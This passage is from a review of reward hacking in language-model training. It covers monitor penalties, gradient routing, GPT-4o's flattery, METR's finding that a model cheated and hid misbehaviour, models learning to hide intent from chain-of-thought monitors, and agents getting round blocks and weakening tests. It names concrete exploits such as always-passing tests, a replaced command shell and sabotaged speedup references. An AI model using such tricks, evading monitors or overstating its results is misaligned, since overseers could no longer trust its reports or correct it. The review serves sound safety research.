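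The policy can also learn from the penalty when every attempt fails. If sixteen attempts all earn 0 for the task, none is better than the average and training has nothing to reinforce. If some of them also break a rule, the penalty gives those attempts a lower reward than the rest.

However, the inaction trap is also most dangerous here, because the penalty may be the only part of the reward that varies. Li and Shi recommend penalising specific actions instead of a lack of progress, and always keeping a reward for finishing the task. They also reward the permitted alternative and show the policy a few examples of it, in case the policy would never try it otherwise. Rewarding good steps doesn't reliably fix the problem by itself. When they added such a reward to the theorem-proving penalty that had stopped all three runs from attempting proofs, one run recovered completely and the other two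 still collapsed.

Exact rules can't capture everything a developer wants. In the simulated airline's customer service, many failures came from misunderstanding what the customer wanted. Li and Shi had the policy's own language model review its conversations, and it detected failures better than hand-written rules did. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the rules. But when the reviewer's verdicts became part of the reward, the policy's average reward fell from 0.01 to 0.00 over training. It rose from 0.10 to 0.35 when the rules replaced the reviewer, and from 0.09 to 0.50 with only the task reward.

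The better detector therefore worked less well as a training signal. Li and Shi argue that a policy will game a learned judge, but these results don't show that it did. They looked for the cause in one comparison, and there they blamed false alarms. Their results also need independent replication, partly because they disclose that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction.

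An exact rule can still leave other routes open. The TerminalBench figures count rule violations, so they would not include damage that the rules don't cover.

### When the monitor misses a whole type of hack

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which the model must combine a list of numbers into a target, using each number once. The model returns both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. A monitor caught every case of the first kind of cheating and none of the other two.

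Under a penalty, the policy stopped writing tests that always pass and instead deleted the check on the numbers in about 26% of its answers. Ward and colleagues got similar results with several penalty sizes, as the formula for the catch rate predicts when p is zero. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

The penalised policy also cheated more than the starting model on a hackable set of LeetCode problems that it had not trained on, in about 39% of its answers compared with 11.5%. It mostly cheated by writing the expected outputs directly into the solution. It almost never used a test that always passes, which was the only hack the penalty had covered.

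Ward and colleagues' alternative, *gradient routing*, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the network learn from an answer. They keep the original network fixed and add two sets of neurons, called "retain" and "forget". Answers that the monitor flags update only the forget neurons, while all other answers update both sets. After training, the researchers delete the forget neurons.

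During training, the policy had no reason to avoid the monitor, because a flagged hack earned as much as an unflagged one. It wrote tests that always pass in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the forget neurons, it cheated in about 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% for the starting model, and the share of puzzles it solved was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When they instead updated both sets of neurons on every answer and then deleted one set, the policy still cheated about 22% of the time, so the reduction in cheating depended on the routing.

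The method may work here because the policy already gets full reward from the hack that the monitor detects, so other hacks offer no advantage. Those other hacks did not become more common. A penalty instead removes the reward from the detected hack, which makes the others relatively more attractive.

In six smaller tasks, the policy did use unrecognised hacks during training, and deleting the forget neurons still removed most of them. One task gave extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor did not recognise "indeed", and a penalised policy learned to say it consistently. Screening, which drops flagged answers, also left hacks that were mostly unrecognised across the six tasks.

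Gradient routing has its own drawbacks. If the policy cheats on every problem during training, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed. To limit this loss, Ward and colleagues trained the retain neurons separately on problems that couldn't be hacked. The number puzzle didn't need this step, but without similar training, performance fell to almost zero in two of the smaller tasks. The method is also unsuitable where a hack does real damage during training, because the hacking continues until training ends.

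Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. Their monitors in these experiments were simple programs, and a language-model judge might make less regular mistakes.

Some methods use no monitor during training. *Inoculation prompting* tells the model to cheat during training and removes the instruction afterwards, so the model may learn to associate cheating with the instruction. It did as well as gradient routing when only half of the puzzles could be hacked, but worse when all of them could. In the LeetCode benchmark, its results varied widely from run to run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt's text, leaving its answers free to change. This kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

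## Reward hacking in deployed and frontier models

The experiments in the last section used small models and loopholes that researchers had planted or already knew about. Developers of commercial models combine many reward signals across many kinds of task, and often have no hidden tests that would expose a hack. They may learn of a problem only when people start using the model.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

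OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the mix of rewards. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI judged that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

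Users never saw most of the answers the model wrote during training, so something, probably a reward model trained on past ratings, had to predict how users would have rated them. The primary signal restrained flattery much as a penalty would, by making flattering answers less rewarding, but OpenAI does not describe it as a dedicated penalty model.

A made-up example shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and all the other signals score the flattering one 0.4 points higher. If the primary signal has a share w of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

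0.6 × w − 0.4 × (1 − w) = w − 0.4

With w = 0.8, candid answers lead by 0.4. Suppose three changes each lower w by 0.15. Each change alone leaves candid answers ahead by 0.25, so a developer who tests the changes one at a time sees candid answers score higher in every test. Together, the three changes lower w to 0.35, which puts flattering answers ahead by 0.05, and training starts to reinforce them. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

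The update generally did well in tests on fixed datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but its launch process had no test for flattery. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

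The user trial was a poor substitute for a reference score because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward came from. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, regardless of how it wins it. The testers' impressions were the most independent evidence OpenAI had, but they were vague and unquantified.

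OpenAI monitored use of the new version and read feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then announced changes, mostly to how it reviews updates. It added tests for flattery, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some users try certain updates early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is qualitative. A test for flattery would probably have caught this update, but it is another fixed test set. Acting on testers' doubts could help with problems nobody has thought to test for, if OpenAI is willing to delay a model that its users like.

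### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. Rogero (2026) summarises the company's explanation in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures than to similar answers that didn't, so the model in training learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of that model's answers, and the habit spread to them.

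The case is harmless, but it involves a risk missing from the experiments in earlier sections. Retraining a reward model or penalty removes the incentive for an exploit, but the exploit remains in answers that developers have already saved as training data. A model trained on those answers starts out using it more often.

In the earlier three-route example, if recycled data had raised the starting share of missed routes from 0.1% to 1%, their share after training at β = 0.2 would have been about 60% instead of 13%.

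### GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tests

In both of OpenAI's cases, a learned reward probably favoured the wrong answers. On programming tasks, the score usually comes from human-written tests, which models can also exploit.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon* as its main measure. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

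In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task rules out, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol obtained information about the hidden tests in one task and source code containing the expected answer in another.

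The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The same runs can give very different answers depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task without cheating three times, cheats four times, and fails without cheating three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, the task is beyond the model's time horizon, at it, or well within it.

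The longest tasks matter most for finding where a strong model's success rate drops to half. After discarding the cheating attempts, METR had no data on several of these tasks. That gap helps explain the upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

If METR caught all the cheating, the time horizon for honest work should lie between the first estimate and the last. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol could never have solved those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes it always could have. But any cheating METR missed counts as success in all three estimates, so even 11.3 hours might be too high.

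METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR tested Sol but did not train it, so no reward was reinforcing cheating on these tasks. The tendency presumably came from OpenAI's training, although METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. The model also cheated outside METR's tests. R&D World reports that OpenAI, in its documentation for GPT-5.6, acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

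METR usually gives a detected cheat the same score as an honest failure. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it would be a weak penalty in training because a model that can't solve a task would lose nothing by trying to cheat. The 3.0-point penalty in the LeetCode benchmark had the same weakness.

### Why visible cheating can be reassuring

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. METR's tests, and incidents that OpenAI shared with it, showed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report this, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's monitoring of the model inside the company and its decision not to train against the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

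Rogero cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues showing that when training penalises models for bad intentions that a monitor finds in their chain of thought, they can learn to hide those intentions while continuing to hack. If the monitor is a language model, as is common, the penalty is a learned one, and the policy has found a way round it.

The same monitor is therefore more trustworthy when developers keep it out of the reward and use it as a reference score. However, it then can't directly discourage the behaviour it detects. Developers can still use its results, for example to repair a faulty task, but repeated repairs also select for behaviour that the monitor misses, though much more slowly than training on its output would.

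METR similarly says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw Sol reasoning about the test environment.

The evidence that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour is fairly weak. The company's success at catching open cheating gives little idea of how often it would catch behaviour that a model hides well, because undetected cases aren't counted. METR acknowledges that an outside evaluation before release can't settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

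Readers also have to trust the arrangement between the two organisations, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's study of what hacking leads to

The cheating described so far mostly made scores unreliable, but a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that it can also lead to other bad behaviour. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks like those in Anthropic's real training runs, and the model learned to hack them. Rogero reports that behaviour such as deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research then became far more common.

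Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so tests limited to conversation would not have detected it.

In a run where Anthropic penalised hacking, the model's misalignment scores did not rise. This encouraging result suggests that developers who keep a model from learning to hack may also avoid the other problems. But it provides little evidence about what happens when a model gets round the penalty. Such a model still learns to hack, and does so in ways that the penalty misses, as Ward and colleagues' policy did on the number puzzle.

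Rogero considers inoculation prompting a more successful remedy. The model still hacks, but its training instructions allow this, which may be why it doesn't go on to misbehave elsewhere. Nobody understands the effect well. The method also keeps hacks visible, so developers can see which training tasks need repair, whereas a penalty that eliminates most hacks may leave only the ones developers can't see.

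Anthropic found that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the effect of inoculation prompting. Later researchers also found gaps in the method and recommend it only in combination with other defences.

### Hacking rates in 2026

Developers now publish some hacking rates of their own. One kind of test gives a model tasks that it can't complete honestly, so a model that appears to succeed must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

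| Impossible tasks | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | no special prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Telling Mythos Preview not to hack roughly halved its hacking rate on coding tasks and cut it by more than two thirds on computer tasks. When told not to hack, Opus 4.6 hacked somewhat less on coding tasks but more on computer tasks.

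Some of these differences may be chance. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts per rate. If that was the sample size, Mythos Preview's lower rate without a special prompt reflects a difference of three hacks.

Opus 4.6 did worse on tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, where it tried to hack in about 80% of attempts. Rogero quotes this finding from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

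Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports a much smaller number. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain access to a service illegitimately. It did so to finish the user's task and not, as far as Anthropic could tell, to pursue a goal of its own.

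The 0.01% for Opus 5 and the 45% for Opus 4.6 can't be compared directly, so they don't show that Opus 5 hacks thousands of times less often. The 0.01% includes only certain kinds of violation that monitoring caught, as a share of all monitored completions, many of which probably gave the model no reason to break a rule. The 45% is a share of tasks on which cheating was the only way to succeed. A developer could lower the 0.01% figure just by giving the model easier work.

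Rates from ordinary programming tasks fall between these extremes. Rogero cites a check in which Cursor, a programming software company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software problems. Another model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. These solutions work, so they pass a test that runs the code, but they don't show whether the model can write the code itself, which is what the people running the test want to know.

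Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, looked at real sessions between programmers and coding agents. It found that agents often overstated their success and weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2% of sessions, this behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

It's unclear whether more capable models hack more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Rogero also cites a second benchmark that showed the same pattern except among Claude models, and a third on which more capable models hacked less. Task difficulty may explain the disagreement. Thaman (2026) found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat, but developers then give it harder tasks.

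### Models that reason about the scorer

The Road Runner agent and the small LeetCode models found their exploits by trial and error. Recent models can also look for exploits deliberately. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the episodes with reward hacking included an explicit justification in the model's chain of thought. In another experiment that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, told OpenAI's o3 model what its users wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed.

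This weakens one protection discussed earlier, that a policy sampling more or less blindly is unlikely to find a very rare route. A model that works out how the scorer operates may try that route on its first attempt. The route's starting probability, measured on easier problems or on problems with no obvious weakness, may then be a poor guide to whether training will find it.

Fixing a check one loophole at a time is also harder when a model deliberately searches for others. When the developers of the Chinese Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried to get round the block with other commands. The block was a hand-written rule, but penalties had similar limits. The same team reports that penalising patterns of activity linked to hacking made hacking less common but did not eliminate it.

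According to Rogero, the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to cheat on the tests they were given. OpenAI had already found its models misusing one of its internal systems and patched the weaknesses, but it continued training. Rogero reports that within days the models had found a new way to use the same system.

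## How to test a penalty with a policy trained to defeat it

Patches like OpenAI's fix only weaknesses that a model has already exploited. To find out how long a penalty will keep working, developers have to train new policies against it, including some that earn extra reward for evading it, and measure the resulting harm.

The test has eight steps:

| Step | What it helps to rule out if the penalty seems to hold |
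|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the penalty model, its threshold and its weight. | The penalty worked only because it kept adapting to one policy. |
| 2. Choose a reference measure of harm that never enters any reward. | The policy learned to avoid flags without avoiding harm. |
| 3. Train ordinary policies on task reward minus penalty. | The intended training leads to a gap in the penalty. |
| 4. Separately train attackers that also earn a bonus for harm. | The penalty held only because harm didn't pay. |
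| 5. Raise the optimisation pressure in stages. | The test stopped before an exploit could spread. |
| 6. Vary the seeds, settings and starting points. | The search was unlucky or badly tuned. |
| 7. Repair the penalty and recheck it on harmless behaviour. | The repair works by flagging nearly everything. |
| 8. Train fresh attackers against the repaired penalty. | The repair covers only the last attack. |

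None of the eight steps completely rules out the explanation it tests. Nobody seems to have published a test of a learned penalty that uses all eight, so most of the evidence comes from reward models, simulated robots and programming tests.

### What ordinary policies and attackers reveal

An attacker's reward can take the form

task reward + κ × harm score − λ × penalty

where κ (kappa) sets the bonus for harm. In the earlier three-route example, suppose attackers earn 2 extra points for any harmful route. A missed route then earns them 4 points, an ordinary route 1 and a caught route −1. After training, missed routes make up these shares of behaviour:

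| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| Attacker | 2% | 29% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At β = 0.5, the ordinary policy shows hardly any sign of the gap, while the attacker takes routes the penalty misses more than a quarter of the time. Attackers can therefore expose a gap at a lower pressure than ordinary training would need.

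Attackers also find gaps that an ordinary policy has no incentive to use. If the routes the penalty misses earned only 1 point for the task, the same as ordinary routes, an ordinary policy would take them 0.1% of the time at every β, but an attacker would take them 96% of the time at β = 0.2. Such a gap is harmless until developers reuse the penalty on a task that rewards harmful behavior. The Pong Blocker was never tested against this kind of attacker, so its success is hard to interpret.

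A successful attacker proves that the penalty makes a mistake somewhere, but a policy in normal training might not find it. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests of reward models, attackers succeeded far more often than over-optimised policies did. Developers might reasonably use a penalty that attackers defeat only under far more optimisation pressure than the planned training will apply. The attackers were badly trained if an ordinary policy finds a harmful route that they missed.

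The bonus shouldn't exceed 4 points in this example. With a larger bonus, attackers would earn a net reward even for harm that the penalty catches, and might learn to accept the penalty instead of evading it. For the same reason, only harm that the penalty missed should count as a successful attack. The reference measure should be broader, though, because attackers can learn other bad behavior too. Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker to game programming tests, and it also became more sycophantic, although it wasn't rewarded for that.

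### New policies against a frozen reward

A learned reward can work well for the policy that trained alongside it but badly for a policy trained on it later. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on comparisons between short clips of an agent's behaviour. The agent that supplied the clips was itself training on the learned reward as the reward model developed. They then froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from random weights, and scored that agent on the true reward.

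In one environment, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the researchers varied the first agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each model, for 50 new agents in all. More training made the first agent better but the new agents worse. Developers who judged the reward models by the first agent's performance would have picked the settings that produced the worst new agents.

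McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons became one-sided. A well-trained agent mostly supplies clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. A penalty that developers keep updating during a run could develop the same weakness, because it learns mainly from the states one policy visits.

In a small grid world, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agent performed about the same with one network or five, so the difference appeared only after retraining.

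These environments are simple, and training the first agent for longer didn't noticeably increase failures in the grid worlds. McKinney and colleagues don't claim that failures in complex tasks have the same cause, or that ensembles would fix them.

Retraining is also a milder test for language models because a new policy normally starts from the same pretrained model as the last one, so it tends to explore similar behaviour. Developers can get more variety by starting from different models or earlier checkpoints. For example, the gift attack on KataGo came from an attacker trained from an early version of the original attacker.

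### When the search finds nothing

If a policy doesn't hack, the search for hacks may just have been weak. EleutherAI built its programming test bed so that each of 26 exploits works on one faulty checker but not on a secure one. It trained Qwen 3 models with many forms of reinforcement learning, including single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback and different mixes of exploits. In one example run, hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that growth wasn't hacking, because the faulty checkers also passed buggy programs that weren't written to exploit them.

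The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A developer who tested a penalty only with Qwen, without asking it to look for exploits, could easily mistake the model's low tendency to exploit for a strength of the penalty.

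Whether GPT-OSS looks safe can depend on the set-up. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained two GPT-OSS models and two Olmo models on programming problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most of the KL penalty weights tried. In another set-up, the prompt left out the loopholes, and the models learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic documents. Both Olmo models still learned to hack, but the GPT-OSS models did not in two runs each.

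In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) got the larger of those GPT-OSS models to hack without ever telling it that exploits existed. They gave it a curriculum and a more varied set of environments. It found its first exploits fairly easily, and in one environment it eventually replaced the command shell with a program that always reported success. Its clean runs in the earlier UK study were therefore poor evidence that it wouldn't learn to hack. In the newer study, Kimi K2.5 never found a hack in one environment, but Yudelson and Ivanov warn that they may have tried too few seeds and settings.

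Developers can check how well their attackers find gaps by planting one. They could make a copy of the penalty that ignores one kind of harm and see whether the attackers exploit it, much as Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge. They could also use tasks like the six small ones that Ward and colleagues tuned until penalties failed. If the attackers can't find a gap that developers know is there, their failure to defeat the real penalty is little evidence that it has no gaps.

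The planted gap should be about as hard to find as the gaps that worry the developers, because finding it shows only that the search can find gaps of that kind. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants hidden solutions and readable tests in 89 programming tasks, warns that its instruments detect only the planted hacks.

Developers also need to measure harm throughout a training run, not only at a fixed stopping point, because hacking can appear late or disappear. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a Qwen model on maths problems with an exploitable hint in the prompt, and varied the hint's complexity. The model took longer to exploit more complicated hints, but it ended close to the maximum reward with every version. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model learned to hack and later stopped.

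Tests should also include tasks the policy can barely do or can't do at all. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five leading models on text games and found that most hacked more as the games got harder.

### Varying the attacker

Attackers are sensitive to their training settings, such as the learning rate. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* measures this for attackers that slightly alter a simulated robot's sensor readings. The researchers trained one type of attacker with 432 combinations of settings and three seeds each, or 1,296 attackers per defended policy. Two other types brought the total to 2,328. For each of six defences, they listed the 5% of the 432 combinations (about 22) that produced the strongest attackers, and found little overlap between the lists.

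Someone who tuned an attacker against one defence and reused its settings on another would therefore probably overrate the second defence. Altering sensor readings is a different problem from evading a penalty, so the amount of overlap may differ, but developers should still tune the attackers again after repairing a penalty.

High reward without an attack did not predict high reward under attack. On HalfCheetah, the policy with the highest reward without an attack fell from 5,666 to −89 under the strongest attack. Another policy earned 4,781 without an attack and 4,111 under its strongest attack.

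An average over attackers can mislead too. Suppose 20 attackers each produce harm in 3% of episodes under penalty A. Under penalty B, 19 produce none and one produces harm in 40% of episodes. The average is 3% for A and 2% for B, which favours B despite its far worse failure. The researchers had a similar case, in which some attacks completely defeated the policy with the best average. They recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers.

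Repeating each setting with new random seeds is also necessary, as the mixed outcomes of identical runs in *Steering RL Training* showed.

### What a row of failed attacks proves

Suppose that a particular kind of search defeats the penalty with probability q. The chance that m independent searches all fail is (1 − q)^m. If all of them do fail, the 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

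upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Failed searches (m) | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The probe penalty in the LeetCode benchmark prevented hacking in all three of its runs, but with so few runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 63%. If 60 searches for a policy that defeats the penalty all failed, the upper bound would be 4.9%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 later runs defeats the penalty is still 1 − 0.951^20, or about 63%.

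The searches must also be independent samples of whatever the developer wants to know about. Suppose 5% of the possible settings always defeat a penalty and the rest never do. If the developer runs sixty seeds of one setting, they will probably all fail, and the developer will learn nothing about the other settings. Sixty settings drawn at random would include at least one that defeats the penalty 95% of the time. With a fixed budget, spreading the runs over many settings is usually better than repeating one setting many times, although a few repeats are needed to see how much results vary between seeds.

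The bound does not apply to a stronger attacker, such as one that trains for ten times as long, starts from a better model or has access to the penalty's code. Its success rate is different, and failures by weaker attackers do not limit how high that rate can be.

### Repairing the tests and attacking them again

The most extensive experiment with automated repair concerns programming tests. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first measured how common such flaws are. They told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without access to the tests. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers released these, with 3,632 records of successful hacks, as a dataset called Terminal Wrench. (An earlier release, described by Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) in *Terminal Wrench*, counted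 331 tasks.)

Many tasks had several separate flaws. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents got around this requirement in three ways, and blocking any one of them would have left the other two open. Some agents installed empty packages under the right names, others started a fake display process, and others replaced the command that lists resolutions with a script that printed the three expected ones.

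Zhong and colleagues' repair method, the *hacker-fixer loop*, gives language models three roles. A hacker tries to pass the tests without doing the task. A fixer changes the tests to block whatever the hacker did. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and if it fails, the loop discards the repair and the fixer tries again. For most of the run, the hacker can read the tests' source code, and fixers on different tasks share repairs that apply generally. The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds, not counting rounds spent only on adopting shared repairs. The hackers are prompted, not trained with reinforcement learning, so the loop doesn't test repairs against a policy that improves over thousands of attempts.

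A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, ran the loop on two benchmarks. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the repairs, with these results:

| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, given a known exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks that succeeded, given no exploit | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

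KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics processors. Its figures cover one task, but the other tasks share the same tests. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and rescored the same programs against each version of the tests. They argue that new attacks would have been the same, since the attackers received no feedback. That is reasonable for one-off attempts, but a policy in training gets feedback with every reward. The 182 saved attacks are a fixed test set, so they can't show whether a policy trained on these tests would find new attacks.

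The loop's own hacker did get feedback. The success rate of the saved attacks fell to 0% by round 8, but the hacker still had not run out of new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, counting those spent only on adopting shared repairs.

One of those exploits shows that repeated failures prove little about what a better-informed search would find. KernelBench measures speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the submitted program. The hacker made the reference do pointless calculations, and the tests reported that its own program was 93,862 times faster. None of 49 attempts without access to the source code used this trick, which puts the success rate of such attempts below about 6%. Hackers with access used it twice.

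By the last round on KernelBench, the repairs had made the tests reject every honest solution. The loop had checked the repairs against one reference program instead of a solver. That program never used the standard method for loading custom code, so the fixers blocked the method without failing the check. The 98% in the table was measured after another call to Gemini 3 Flash, which relaxed two of the repairs. The equivalent fault in a learned penalty is a rise in false alarms, which was enough to stop the policy from learning its task in Li and Shi's experiment.

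On Terminal Bench, where the solver was a language model, the repairs still lowered honest success by 11 points and left many exploits open. An attacker with no hint succeeded in 17% of attempts, but in three tries it succeeded at least once on 30% of tasks. The share of tasks with a working exploit matters more for training than the success rate per attempt, because a policy may try each task hundreds of times.

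When the loop's hacker had no access to the source code, the resulting repairs raised the success rate of known exploits from 43% to 51%, not counting attempts that turned out to be honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues think the fixers had added scripts that those exploits could take over. A repaired penalty may likewise have new gaps, so only replaying earlier exploits is not an adequate test.

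### Attackers that fool the harm score

An attacker is trained on a harm score, which it can raise without doing any harm. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, when they trained a language model to get past safety filters for a bank's AI systems. In one task, the attacker had to get a given piece of personal data past a detector. If it leaves the data out, the detector finds nothing and the attack looks successful. The researchers therefore give credit only when the data is present.

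In other tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the attack had made the system break a particular policy. It sometimes counted an attack as successful because of an unrelated fault in the reply. The researchers picked out 274 attacks counted as successful where the judge's explanation suggested this mistake. One researcher reviewed them all and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal.

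They selected these cases because they looked suspicious, so the number doesn't show how common false wins are. Liu and colleagues also point out that a judge's error isn't proof that the attacker learned to exploit it. Exploitation is more likely if false wins become more common during training, although attacks can also drift toward cases the judge handles poorly without being rewarded for its mistakes.

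The harm score that attackers train on therefore has to be separate from the reference measure. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%, but that agreement doesn't help where Opus is wrong. A different model that they hadn't trained on those verdicts rejected 223 of the 274 false wins.

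A judge that depends on the attacker's written reasoning could also become less reliable if training changes how the attacker reasons, even if the attacker's actions stay the same. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the reasoning from recorded hacks, the rate at which a judge ranked a hack as more suspicious than an honest attempt fell from 97% to 92%.

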